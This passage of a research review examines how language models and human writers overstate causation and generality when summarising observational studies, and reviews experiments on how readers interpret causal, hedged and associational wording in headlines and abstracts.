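Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with the simple request (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek made broad claims in 41 more summaries, while LLaMA, which had little room to increase, did so in four more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in seven fewer, which could be chance.

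The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also made a difference. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting, but a newsroom that builds its own headline tool usually can.

### Why caution and accuracy might work differently

Part of the puzzle is that Peters and Chin-Yee didn't grade causal wording separately, so the accuracy request may have improved it, worsened it or done nothing. A model told to "be accurate" could keep "associated with" but switch to the present tense, and the summary would still count as generalised even though its causal wording was fine. The contrast between the two requests also doesn't hold for every model, since asking for caution apparently failed with GPT-4.1 and asking for accuracy did no harm with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

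To explain why asking for accuracy made summaries broader, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest something like "ironic rebound", a finding from psychology in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more. They say this remains to be tested in models. The GPT-4.1 results count against a simple version of the idea, in which mentioning an error makes a model more likely to commit it. A note warning that the study couldn't establish causation cut causal summaries by more than half.

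The difference may instead be that a request for caution tells the model what to change. "Don't introduce inaccuracies" leaves that open, and the model may not treat a broad claim as inaccurate. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret generic statements, and found that the models interpreted them more broadly than scientists did. A model that takes "parental warmth is protective" to be what the authors meant would not treat the sentence as an error. But the study tested how models interpret such sentences, and the researchers inferred the effect on the summaries models write.

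The fall from 99.3% to 41.7% is firmer evidence that specific information helps, because the researchers themselves added the note to the same abstracts. The result covers one model and 28 abstracts. The disclaimers in some of Carro's abstracts seemed to make almost no difference. Isch's note may have helped more because it named the study design instead of giving a general warning.

Training could also play a part. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer confident, widely useful answers, models will learn to give them. Okumura offers this explanation, as do Peters and Chin-Yee, but neither experiment varied the training. It would explain why models exaggerate in general, and perhaps the effect of asking about real-world significance, but not why asking for accuracy makes the exaggeration worse.

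Summary length could also explain the result. One broad claim was enough for a summary to count as generalised, so a longer summary had more chances to include one. If the accuracy request made models write more, the number of generalised summaries could rise even if each sentence was as careful as before. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical models adjust for temperature and repeated tests but not for length.

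None of these studies directly tested these explanations. To do so, researchers could give the same models the same articles with both requests, hold the length fixed, and grade every claim separately for scope and causal strength.

### Caution as a remedy

Asking for caution and stating the study design is well worth doing when summarising observational research with a recent model. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, and an average of 5.0% is low given that the abstracts being summarised often overstate causation themselves.

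Isch's articles were all cross-sectional, though, so fewer causal claims always counted as better, and a model that never made one would have scored perfectly. If the same model wrote about a randomised vaccine trial, it might write that vaccination "is linked to" fewer infections, which understates good evidence. A news organisation that puts a permanent request for caution into its headline tool should also check how the tool words headlines about trials.

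Causal wording may also be harder to prevent in headlines than in summaries, because headlines have less room for qualifications and editors want people to click on them. Carro's team asked for honesty and catchiness in the same prompt, and every model still wrote causal headlines. The team didn't test a prompt without the request for honesty, so it isn't clear whether that request had any effect.

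In a news feed, the publisher or platform writes the prompt, and readers never see it. Chatbot users write their own, and those who find research papers hard to read are likely to ask for plain language, one of the two requests that made causal overstatement worse. The Computational Social Science Lab also warns that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the attitudes of the person asking, so a coffee enthusiast and a sceptic might get different accounts of one study. Either of them could ask the model to reconsider whether the finding is causal, as Okumura did, but only if they thought the first answer might be wrong.

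## How readers interpret "causes", "can cause" and "linked to"

The harm from a stronger verb depends first on whether readers notice that it is stronger. Researchers have tested this with human-written headlines and short conclusions. The results should also apply to AI-written headlines if readers interpret the same wording the same way regardless of its source.

### Three groups of wording

To find out whether readers hear the differences between Sumner's seven levels of claim strength, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments with headlines that connected two things, such as being breastfed and behaving well as a child. Participants either rated the headlines or ranked them, according to how far one thing caused the other. They distinguished three groups:

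- direct cause, such as "makes" or "increases", which they took as the most causal
- can cause, such as "can make" or "can increase"
- moderate cause, which covers "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with"

Participants did not consistently distinguish between the phrases in the "moderate" group, even though those phrases make different claims. Suppose a large trial shows that coffee has no effect on depression. "Daily coffee is associated with lower rates of depression" would still be a true report of the survey, but "Daily coffee may reduce the risk of depression" would have raised a possibility that turned out to be false.

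So a language model that changes "is associated with" to "may reduce" alters the headline's literal meaning more than readers' interpretation of it. Changing it to "reduces" is much worse, because readers do interpret that wording differently. On this evidence, an editor who softens "reduces" to "may reduce" helps readers about as much as one who rewrites the headline in associational wording.

This also affects how to interpret the error rates for models. Carro's rates include hedged headlines, so the share that readers would read as plainly causal is probably lower. Yu's count of unhedged claims is closer to what readers notice. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) uses a similar rule. Its software can distinguish "may cause" from "associated with", but the researchers merged the two because general readers struggle to separate them. They counted "can" plus a causal verb as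 causal, and found a causal claim in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from research abstracts.

"Can" often means that an effect exists but doesn't happen every time, while "might" expresses doubt about whether it exists. Stephan and Waldmann found in *On causal claims, contingencies, and inference* that people infer a stronger causal link from "C causes E" than from "C can cause E". A reader of "Coffee can reduce depression" may be quite sure that coffee works but expect it to help fewer people than a reader of "Coffee reduces depression" would. A single rating of how causal the headline sounds would mix up those two judgements.

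Ranking headlines also makes people compare wordings, which they don't normally do in a news feed. The differences may be smaller when each person sees only one wording. In *Communicating research findings*, Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026) gave each participant one of five linking terms and found that many readers saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", though only "affects" is plainly causal. They used a convenience sample and just three topics, and always put a clear description of the results before the linking term. They acknowledge that answers might have varied more without that description.

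Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, also gave each person a single type of wording. They randomly assigned students in an American statistics course to one of six types, with 661 students taking part at the start of the course and 473 near the end. Some read that vaping "caused an increase in anxiety levels", others that it "was associated with higher levels of anxiety", and others that, according to skeptics, anxious students might be more likely to take up vaping. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that one thing had caused the other.

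No wording raised the average rating more than about seven points above the skeptics' version. At the start of the course, the explicitly causal wordings did not score noticeably higher than the associational ones. The topic affected ratings more than the wording did, although the instructions told students to rely only on the evidence in front of them. These were students at one university, and a confidence rating is already partly a measure of belief. But ordinary readers will probably distinguish few, if any, more groups than the three Adams's team found, because the task drew attention to the wording.

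### The causal message in "associated with"

Readers could fail to distinguish "might cause" from "associated with" because they treat both as weak, or because they infer a causal claim from both. Gershman and Ullman looked for this implied claim, called a causal implicature, using invented words so that readers couldn't rely on what they knew about the topic.

In their first study, 200 Americans read sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", or the same sentence with letters in place of names. They then chose whether it was more likely that Themaglin causes Pneuben or that Pneuben causes Themaglin. If the sentence implied nothing about cause, the answers should have split evenly. Instead, 77% of answers about the invented names and 62% of those about letters treated the second thing as the cause, reading "X is associated with Y" as "Y causes X".

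The second study added a change in risk or probability to the wording, as in "Ceflar is associated with a lower risk of Agoriv". This reversed the direction, and between 82% and 94% of answers, depending on the exact phrase, made the first thing the cause. Most health headlines take this form, including the careful version of the coffee headline.

The second study also included the plain sentence, but this time the answers did not differ significantly from an even split. Gershman and Ullman suspect that the questions about risk had made participants read the plain sentence more carefully.

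Because the choice was forced, people who thought neither thing caused the other still had to pick a direction. A 77% majority therefore shows which direction seemed likelier, but not how many people believed in a cause at all. In the third study, Gershman and Ullman gave 100 new participants another option, that the two things were not directly related but a third factor was related to both. With the risk and probability sentences, people still typically chose "X causes Y". With the plain sentence, most chose the new option. The other 47% chose a causal direction, and more of them now chose X as the cause than chose Y.

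Even the new option, that a third factor was responsible, was a claim about causes. Participants couldn't answer "I can't tell", which is the right response to a bare correlation between two unknown substances. The study therefore can't show how many readers would decline to draw a conclusion on their own.

Gershman and Ullman raise two other explanations for the risk results. Participants may have noticed that X could raise the chance of Y by more than Y raises the chance of X, and used that imbalance as a stand-in for causation. Or they may have read "X" as "doing X", which suggests an intervention. The second reading is hard to avoid with real headlines. "Daily coffee" already means drinking coffee, so a reader can easily picture someone starting the habit and becoming less depressed.

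### Guessing which question a sentence answers

Gershman and Ullman didn't explain why readers infer one causal direction from a sentence about association. *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language* (Lassiter and Franke, 2024) proposes that readers guess which question the sentence is meant to answer.

People constantly infer things that a speaker hasn't said. In one example, a customer asks whether $8 will buy a bottle of Kraken rum, and the clerk replies that it will buy a bottle of Black Seal. The clerk has answered the question the customer would have asked next, so the customer understands, without being told, that Kraken costs more than $8.

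The same guesswork can turn a correlation into a cause. A sign on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. Lassiter and Franke describe how a reader might get from there to a causal claim:

1. The sign recommends the stairs, so the reader wonders why anyone should take them.
2. The reader treats the sentence about active adults as the answer.
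3. That sentence fits more than one explanation. Exercise might sharpen the mind, or people with sharp minds might exercise more.
4. Only the explanation in which exercise sharpens the mind gives anyone a reason to take the stairs.
5. The reader concludes that this is what the writer meant.

"A is associated with B" includes no recommendation to help readers interpret it, so they have to rely on the sentence itself. English speakers usually begin a sentence with what it is about. If readers assume that this sentence is about A and answers the question "What causes A?", they will take B to be the cause. That would produce the odd "B causes A" result.

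Lassiter and Franke tested the idea in three experiments, with 203, 221 and 413 participants. Each person saw one sentence with invented words and chose between "A causes B" and "B causes A".

| Experiment | Sentence | Chose B as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A is associated with B | 68% |
| 1a | A and B are associated | 30% |
| 1b | Speaking of A, it is associated with B | 54% |
| 1b | Speaking of B, A is associated with it | 68% |
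| 1c | The drug A is associated with B | 12% |
| 1c | A is associated with the drug B | 89% |
| 1c | The disease A is associated with B | 83% |
| 1c | A is associated with the disease B | 52% |

The 68% in Experiment 1a reproduces Gershman and Ullman's first result. These participants saw no questions about risk, which fits the suspicion that such questions had affected the results of the later studies. Lassiter and Franke expected the preference to weaken or vanish with "A and B are associated", where neither A nor B is the subject on its own, but it reversed. They suggest that English speakers tend to name causes before effects in pairs joined by "and", as in "cause and effect".

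The results of Experiment 1b went against the theory, which predicted that "speaking of B" would make B the topic, prompt the question "What causes B?" and make A the more common choice. Instead, 68% chose B, the same rate as for the ordinary sentence. The researchers suggest that "speaking of" may not mark the topic as they intended, but there is still no direct evidence that making B the topic prompts that question.

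Experiment 1c fits much better. Nearly nine in ten people took the drug to be the cause, wherever it appeared in the sentence. People usually take a drug on purpose, so what led them to take it is uninteresting, while its effects are worth reporting. With a disease, both causes and effects are interesting, and word order again affected what people took to be the cause.

People might instead have chosen the drug as the cause because they know that drugs have effects. Lassiter and Franke think this is unlikely, since taking a drug also has causes. But they accept that people may have learned from experience that speakers talk more about what drugs do, and so may not have been guessing what question the speaker was answering.

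Goodwin and Hawkins, in *Lexical Preferences, Causal Inference, and QUDs*, prefer an explanation based on the verb. They found that the tendency to treat the second thing as the cause was stronger for some verbs than others, but no verb reversed it. They suggest that "associated with" may come before a cause more often than before an effect in ordinary use, and that readers learn this pattern. This would explain the differences between verbs and the failure of "speaking of", but not, by itself, why the word "drug" overrides the tendency so completely.

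For most headlines this dispute matters little, because readers know what coffee and depression are. Word order could matter more when a headline links a disease to something unfamiliar. Going by Experiment 1c, "Depression linked to additive" would more strongly suggest that an obscure additive causes depression than "Additive linked to depression" would. A language model could therefore make a headline sound more causal by swapping two nouns, and a grade based on the verb would miss the change.

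### A mistake or a reasonable inference

Lassiter and Franke dispute the long-standing view among statisticians that inferring cause from correlation is a failure of reasoning, which one popular theory blames on ingrained bias. They argue that people who couldn't tell correlation from causation would struggle with simple everyday tasks. They also cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every correlation that isn't an accident has some causal explanation, even if that explanation is a third factor. A reader can therefore infer fairly safely that something causal lies behind an association.

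The step from "something causal" to "coffee prevents depression" depends on the listener assuming that the speaker is trying to help, and so would only mention an association relevant to what the listener wants to know. If someone worried about depression asks what might help and is told that coffee drinkers have less of it, they can reasonably take this as a suggestion to drink coffee. Lassiter and Franke also ran an experiment on practical decisions, and it gives some preliminary support to the idea that such inferences affect choices. They concede that they can't rule out bias, because a theory of bias can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

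Their argument is a good account of what speakers mean. Readers may even be right about what the scientists think, since some researchers who wrote "associated with" were presumably looking for a cause, given the journal restrictions that Feeney and colleagues describe. But the coffee survey can't show that coffee prevents depression, whatever the researchers suspect, so a reader can interpret the sentence sensibly and still end up with a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

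Readers who make this inference also assume that someone thought the association was worth mentioning. When Carro's team gave models an abstract about UFO sightings and patents, the models wrote headlines because the team had prompted them to. A reader of an automated feed who reasons "they wouldn't report this unless it mattered" may be relying on a choice that no one made.

### Generic statements

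A causal verb in the present tense also suggests that a finding holds widely. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) compares "Fire causes smoke" with "John runs" because both generalise from particular events, such as one fire producing smoke or John running yesterday. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is both a causal claim and a generalisation, so readers can misjudge the cause, how many people the finding applies to, or both.

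*Generics in science communication* compared how 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, interpreted such statements. The researchers wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: a bare generic, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the same questions 50 times.

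Across all the groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Hedging also made conclusions less credible (by 0.14 points). The past tense made them very slightly more credible (by 0.05), so writers have little reason to worry that "reduced" will sound less convincing than "reduces".

The gaps between groups were of a similar size. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower on how widely they apply, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so knowledge of the subject probably matters more than a postgraduate degree. The models' ratings were higher than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The gaps in credibility ratings were larger, at 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for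 DeepSeek.

The researchers also asked people and AI models which wording would best report a finding about a treatment. Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its responses. DeepSeek was closer to people and mostly chose the "suggests" version.

Few people in that exercise liked "might", and one complained that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all". This is a problem for anyone who wants to fix causal headlines by adding "may". Readers may take "may reduce" to be no more causal than "is associated with", but they may also learn less from it. In contrast, "the study suggests" shows them where the claim comes from.

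The effects look smaller with actual headlines. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults 18 real health headlines in the original generic form, in the past tense, or with the word "some" added. Participants estimated what percentage of the group in the headline, such as patients or teenagers, would benefit. Their estimates averaged 54.2% for the generic headlines and 55.0% for the past-tense ones, a difference well within what chance could produce. Adding "some" lowered the average to 50.0%.

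The past tense may have mattered in one study and not in the other because their readers differed. In the study that compared experts with laypeople, it lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, while Clelland and Haigh recruited only members of the public. If this explanation is right, part of the overgeneralising that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in AI summaries makes little difference to ordinary readers. They would take much the same message from "Online therapy helped teens" as from "Online therapy helps teens", and a model that dropped the word "some" would mislead them slightly more than one that changed the tense.

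## How far causal wording changes what readers believe

A reader can notice that "reduces" is stronger than "linked to" and still not believe the causal claim. The most informative experiment so far is by Calvin Isch and colleagues, who asked the same people what a study showed and what they thought was true. It used scientists' abstracts, and the other experiments on this question also used human-written text, so all the evidence about AI-generated headlines is indirect.

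### One abstract in four versions

Isch's team recruited its 1,105 American graduates through Prolific, an online research platform. Most of them read one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals, in one of four randomly assigned versions. The note warned that the study could not establish causality on its own, and the "AI" feedback pointed out problems of interpretation.

| Version | Readers | Agreement that the study gave causal evidence, compared with the original | Causal summaries |
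|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal phrasing | 216 | – | 71.3% |
| Original plus note | 229 | 0.4 lower | 64.2% |
| Original plus note and "AI" feedback | 202 | Significantly lower | 59.4% |
| Rewrite in associational wording | 240 | 0.3 lower | 49.6% |

The remaining 218 people answered questions about their own beliefs, then read an abstract and answered again.

Readers rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.56 for the fall in agreement with the note and 0.07 to 0.43 for the fall with the rewrite. The intervals overlap heavily, so it isn't clear that the note worked better. Groups of this size would produce intervals of that width for a standardised effect, so the note's effect of 0.4 is probably 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the note lowered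 average agreement by 0.6 of a point. A randomly chosen reader of the plain original would then agree more strongly than a randomly chosen reader of the original with the note about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the note had no effect.

Silicon Canals reports that the average answer in every group stayed on the "agree" side of the scale. Many people who had just read that the study couldn't establish causality must still have agreed that it provided causal evidence. They could reasonably agree if they took the question to be whether the study provided any evidence of a causal link. If coffee prevents depression, coffee drinkers should have less of it, so the correlation is some evidence that coffee prevents depression.

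The rewrite cut the share of causal summaries by 21.7 percentage points, the feedback by 11.9 and the note by 7.1. Only the first two reductions were significant, but a rough calculation from the group sizes gives an interval for the note that runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 16. People in the feedback group had also read the note, and their rate was 4.8 points lower than in the note-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. So the experiment doesn't establish that adding feedback works better than the note alone. It does show that the rewrite reduced causal summaries by 14.6 points more than the note did.

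None of the altered versions significantly changed whether readers expected a change in the cause to change the outcome. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations on this measure, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

People's beliefs after reading an abstract differed only slightly from the answers given before reading, which helps to explain this result. If a whole abstract barely changes what people believe, its choice of verbs is unlikely to have much effect.

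### Why the three measures disagree

The note nearly gives away the answer to the direct question. Readers learned from it that the study couldn't establish causality, and the researchers then asked them whether the study gave causal evidence. The fall in agreement shows that people read the note and took some of it in, but it may not show much more than that.

Someone writing a summary tends to reuse the phrases they have just read, and the note left every causal verb in place. People who read the rewrite had to come up with a causal verb themselves, and about half of them did. They may have inferred a cause, as most of Gershman and Ullman's participants did from sentences about risk. They may also just have wanted plainer English. "Exercise improves mood" is a natural way to shorten "exercise is associated with better mood", even for a person who wouldn't defend the claim if asked. (Software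 coded the summaries, so it judged the phrasing and not what the writer meant.)

Readers can dismiss the coffee survey and still expect coffee to help without contradicting themselves, because the question about changing the cause isn't about the study.

The Computational Social Science Lab writes on its website that people were "more likely to believe findings were causal" when abstracts used causal phrasing. This fairly summarizes people's answers about the study, but the wording made no detectable difference to what they expected to happen in the world.

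For a publisher who wants readers to grade the evidence correctly, a note looks at least as good as a rewrite, but it looks clearly worse for helping them describe the finding correctly afterwards. On this evidence, neither would do much to change what graduates already think about the topic.

### When the text is one or two sentences long

Hill and colleagues used text closer in length to a headline. Their statistics students read a sentence or two about each of four invented studies, always in the same type of wording, and rated their confidence in statements such as "Vaping made the students more anxious". The researchers kept the word "cause" out of the question to avoid revealing what they were studying.

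Students were fairly confident even with the skeptics' explanation, the most cautious of the six versions, giving it an average rating of 54.3 out of 100 at the start of the course and 58.7 near the end. "Caused" raised the average by about seven points. "Was associated with higher levels" raised it by three or four, though the intervals for that wording included zero.

Replacing "caused" with "associated with higher" lowered readers' confidence by roughly three or four points out of 100, and adding a rival explanation lowered it by about a further three or four. Hill and colleagues warn that their scale was untested and that random error in the answers may have made the effects look smaller than they were, but even an effect twice as big would not be large.

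The differences between topics ranged from almost nothing to nearly 40 points, and half were at least as large as the biggest effect of wording. At the start of the course, students were more confident about vaping and about study abroad, which was linked to graduating on time, than about yoga or an after-school reading programme. The claim in the reading example was that the programme had made children worse at reading. Students may have found this implausible, or seen at once that struggling readers are the ones who sign up.

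Prior belief may explain this, as Hill and colleagues suggest, but they asked students how much they knew and cared about each topic, not how likely they had thought the causal link was beforehand. The topics also differed in other ways, including how obvious the alternative explanation was.

### How prior belief limits the effect

There is a good theoretical reason to expect wording to matter less for people who already have an opinion. Suppose a reader treats "Daily coffee is associated with lower rates of depression" as twice as likely to appear if coffee works as if it doesn't, and "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" as three times as likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds that coffee works by two or by three. (Both numbers are invented.)

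| Belief that coffee works, before reading | After "is associated with" | After "reduces" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 13.6% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 0.8 points |

The same change of verb has ten times as much effect on the undecided reader as on the convinced one. An experiment that averages over all three readers will find an effect somewhere in between, depending on how many participants had already made up their minds. The calculation also assumes that readers treat the two headlines as different evidence. A reader who infers a cause from both would multiply their odds by about the same number, so the wording would make almost no difference whatever they believed before.

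The Tylenol poll experiment is an extreme case of wording having little effect. According to Busch, the researchers expected the most agreement with "a mere link", less with "increases risk" and the least with "causes", but the answers hardly varied. Dolan (2026), in *Republicans much more likely to think Tylenol in pregnancy is tied to autism*, reports that respondents' party mattered far more than the wording of the question. Researchers cannot assign party at random, so this comparison shows who agreed but not why. Still, if many people had made up their minds about Tylenol before the poll, the wording would have had little effect on their answers.

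Most health headlines are less political than that, but many are about coffee, wine, exercise or vitamins, topics that readers have already heard dozens of claims about. A causal headline about an unfamiliar food additive could change beliefs more, though fewer people would probably read it.

### Adding an explanation

Prior belief can also make a text more misleading, at least when readers are asked about the study. In Myint and colleagues' smoking quiz, the only claim in both descriptions was that smoking "is related to" lung cancer, but adding a sentence about carcinogens in smoke nearly doubled the share of students who called the analysis causal.

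The effect appeared again when the researchers repeated the quiz in a later run of the course. Among the 437 students who had the same answer options as before, 34.2% called the analysis causal when they were given the explanation, compared with 14.3% when they weren't. In the other versions of the quiz that offered "causal" as an answer, the difference was 14 to 16 percentage points in both runs.

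In the first run, among students whose four options didn't include "causal", the explanation lowered the share of correct answers by about seven points, from 88.2% to 80.9%. Among students who could choose "causal", the share fell by 17 points, from 76.9% to 59.9%. The same sentence therefore appeared much more misleading when "causal" was an option.

Myint and colleagues suspect belief bias, the tendency to judge a statistical claim by how plausible it is instead of by the data and methods. Students who already knew that smoking causes cancer may have answered a question about smoking when the quiz asked about the analysis. The researchers therefore expected a smaller effect with a less familiar example, whereas in the coffee calculation familiarity makes the effect of wording smaller. Both can be true because the quiz measures how readers judge the analysis, while the coffee calculation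 measures how strongly they believe the claim. Knowing that a claim is true makes it easier to overrate the study behind it, but leaves little room to believe the claim more strongly.

An explanation could have the same effect in a summary below an AI-written headline. A model might accurately report the coffee survey's result as an association, then add an accurate sentence on how caffeine acts on the brain. The survey would still look like better evidence than it is. The quiz tested one example on people who had just learned the definitions, so the size of the effect on ordinary readers is unknown.

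### Rewriting whole news stories

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) found much larger effects in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. Spin here means misrepresenting a study, intentionally or not, in a way that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. They found 30 published news stories with spin in both headline and text, and rewrote each one without it. They then gave 900 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, one story each and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

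| Research behind the story | Average with spin | Average without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials in people, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Dividing by the spread of the answers gives standardised effects of about 0.7 to 0.9, roughly twice the effect of the note in Isch's experiment. This question was about whether the treatment works rather than the quality of the study, and Isch's team failed to shift that kind of belief.

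One likely reason is that the researchers replaced the drugs' names with invented ones. People can't have a firm opinion of a drug they have never heard of, so these readers fall near the middle row of the table about coffee.

The other reason is that the two versions differed in far more than a verb. Boutron and colleagues changed every headline, removed exaggerated language from 29 of the 30 stories, cut or altered interviews with experts in 18, and added cautions to all 30. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution stated that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage win approval for patients. A reader who has just learned this has good reason to give a lower number, even if the original story contained no exaggeration. The trials measure the combined effect of removing spin and adding information, so they cannot isolate the effect of the headline.

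The largest difference came from stories about randomised trials, where a causal claim can be sound. The problem with those stories was probably something else, such as leaving out side effects. Stories about early trials are a closer match for causal overstatement, because without random assignment a patient's recovery might have had another cause. Boutron and colleagues had planned a trial with stories about observational studies, which would have been the closest match, but they couldn't find suitable stories.

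The readers weren't typical either. The team emailed 80,763 members to get its 900 responses, and most participants were women over 50. More than half said they relied on health news when making health decisions, so a misleading story could matter more than usual for them.

### A misleading headline above an accurate article

To isolate a headline's effect, researchers have to change the headline and keep the article the same. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues did this in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (2014). Their misleading headlines stressed a minor point over the article's main one without saying anything false. For example, one stressed a small recent rise in burglaries when the article described a long decline.

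Participants read the whole article, then answered questions about what it said and what they would infer from it. Misleading headlines on factual articles impaired readers' memory for the details, but readers still mostly drew the right inferences. For example, someone who saw the headline about rising burglaries could work out from the figures that the long-term trend was downward. The opinion pieces set an expert's view against another person's, and headlines that stressed the other person's view shifted readers' inferences.

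Ecker and colleagues give two explanations. A headline leads readers to interpret the article in a particular way, and readers who notice that the two don't match have trouble updating their first impression. Either explanation could apply to a causal headline.

The article under a causal headline may do even less to correct readers' impressions than the burglary figures did. A falling crime rate contradicts a headline about rising crime, but "Coffee drinkers had lower rates of depression" is consistent with "Coffee reduces the risk of depression", and many readers would take it as confirmation. To correct the impression, the article would probably need to include another possible explanation for the difference, like the skeptics' explanation in Hill's experiment.

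The experiment didn't vary causal claims, and it made people read articles that many would have skipped. It is therefore best read as showing how much an article can correct the impression left by a headline under good conditions, a correction that people who see only the headline don't get.

### Numeracy and training

Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, tested whether readers who are good with numbers resist causal headlines. Their participants were University of Oklahoma students, who read excerpts from real news articles about correlations. In the first study, 200 students read four excerpts and rated their agreement with statements such as "According to the article, watching a lot of TV causes dementia" from 1 to 6. Agreement counted as a misunderstanding, and the average rating was 3.59.

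Numeracy had almost no direct relationship with misunderstanding (a correlation of −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Scores on a test of scientific reasoning had a stronger correlation with misunderstanding, at −0.28. Numerate students tended to reason better about science, and the researchers estimated that, through this better reasoning, one standard deviation more numeracy was associated with 0.06 standard deviations less misunderstanding. A second study, with 342 students and two of the excerpts, found a similarly small link between numeracy and less overconfidence in one's answer. Two thirds of the students in the first study failed an attention check, so careless answers may have hidden a stronger relationship.

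Perrin and colleagues, who study how people mistake correlations for causes, write that numeracy "exerted a significant indirect effect" on misunderstanding. This is a causal claim based on a correlation. The researchers did not assign students' levels of numeracy, so general ability or an interest in science could explain the pattern.

The excerpts were also an imperfect test of misreading. One came from an article headlined "Vitamin D deficiency increases risk of severe or fatal COVID-19", so a student who agreed that, "according to the article", low vitamin D causes severe illness may have accurately reported the journalist's claim. The other excerpt in the second study came from an article headlined "Watching too much TV linked to increased risk of dementia". From the students' answers, Perrin and colleagues estimate that about 75% of American adults would misread the vitamin D article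 and about 70% the TV one. The rates are close despite the different verbs, but the topics differed too, and the team didn't vary the wording of either article.

Training may matter more for how people respond to careful wording. At the start of Hill's course, only students who had already taken statistics rated every other wording clearly higher than the skeptics' version. Students without that training rated only "caused" clearly higher. In the Tylenol experiment, too, graduates were the ones who agreed less when the statement used "caused". If this pattern holds generally, associational wording mainly helps readers who have learned what it means. Everyone in Isch's experiment had a degree, so the rewrite might have less effect on the wider public.

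Wording can influence experts too. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of earlier research, describes a trial in which Boutron's team showed cancer researchers abstracts with and without spin. With spin, the researchers rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (interval 0.07 to 1.35), although they rated the trial as less rigorous. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* tested abstracts on psychology researchers and found that the causally ambiguous verb "predict" can make a study seem better and more relevant to policy. Its effect on support for the conclusion was less consistent, and was significant only among participants from one of three recruiting sources. Some participants may have taken "predict" to refer to forecasting, which would make it a poor substitute for "linked to".

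### From abstracts to headlines

Headlines may affect readers' beliefs more than abstracts do. A headline has no room for the sample size or study design, so readers have nothing to check a causal verb against. Spin also had a larger effect in news stories (1.7 to 2.3 points) than in abstracts (0.71 points). Boutron and colleagues suggest that this is because abstracts contain less spin and more detail about the research, but also because the cancer researchers who read the abstracts were more experienced readers than the patients who read the news stories. Because both the readers and the texts differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the format.

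Causal wording may have less effect in a headline than in the abstracts Isch's team tested. The team could change every causal phrase in an abstract, while an editor fixing a headline usually changes one verb. The participants had also agreed to read carefully and knew that questions would follow, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed may give a headline a second or two and forget it. Abstracts from leading journals carry some authority, which a headline in a feed may lack. Hill's descriptions, the closest of these texts to a headline in length, produced small effects even though students had little else to go on.

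The results for readers' summaries probably carry over best to headlines. Someone who has seen only "Coffee reduces the risk of depression" has no other wording to repeat, so they are likely to use the same verb when they describe the study. The effect on belief is harder to predict. For familiar subjects it is probably small, as it was for Isch's graduates. For a new drug or an obscure chemical it could be larger, though still far less than the two points that Boutron's team got by rewriting whole stories.

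Repetition could change this estimate. These experiments each measured the effect of one reading session, but a person who follows health news may see the same claim about coffee many times. Small shifts in belief could add up, particularly if readers take each new headline as independent confirmation when all of them come from one survey. The shifts could also get smaller as the reader becomes convinced, as they would in the coffee calculation.

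## Whether changed beliefs change choices, searches and sharing

A reader who comes to believe that coffee prevents depression may not change how much coffee they drink. Isch's team couldn't detect an effect of wording even on what graduates expected to happen if the cause changed, so the effect on behaviour could easily be smaller.

Most experiments on this question ask people what they would do, or what they think others would do. Fewer put money at stake, namely one large series on causal stories and a small test of donations. There is plenty of data from people using real websites, but it covers only clicks. People wrote all the texts in these studies except one set of summaries by an early OpenAI model.

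### A choice between one crop and two

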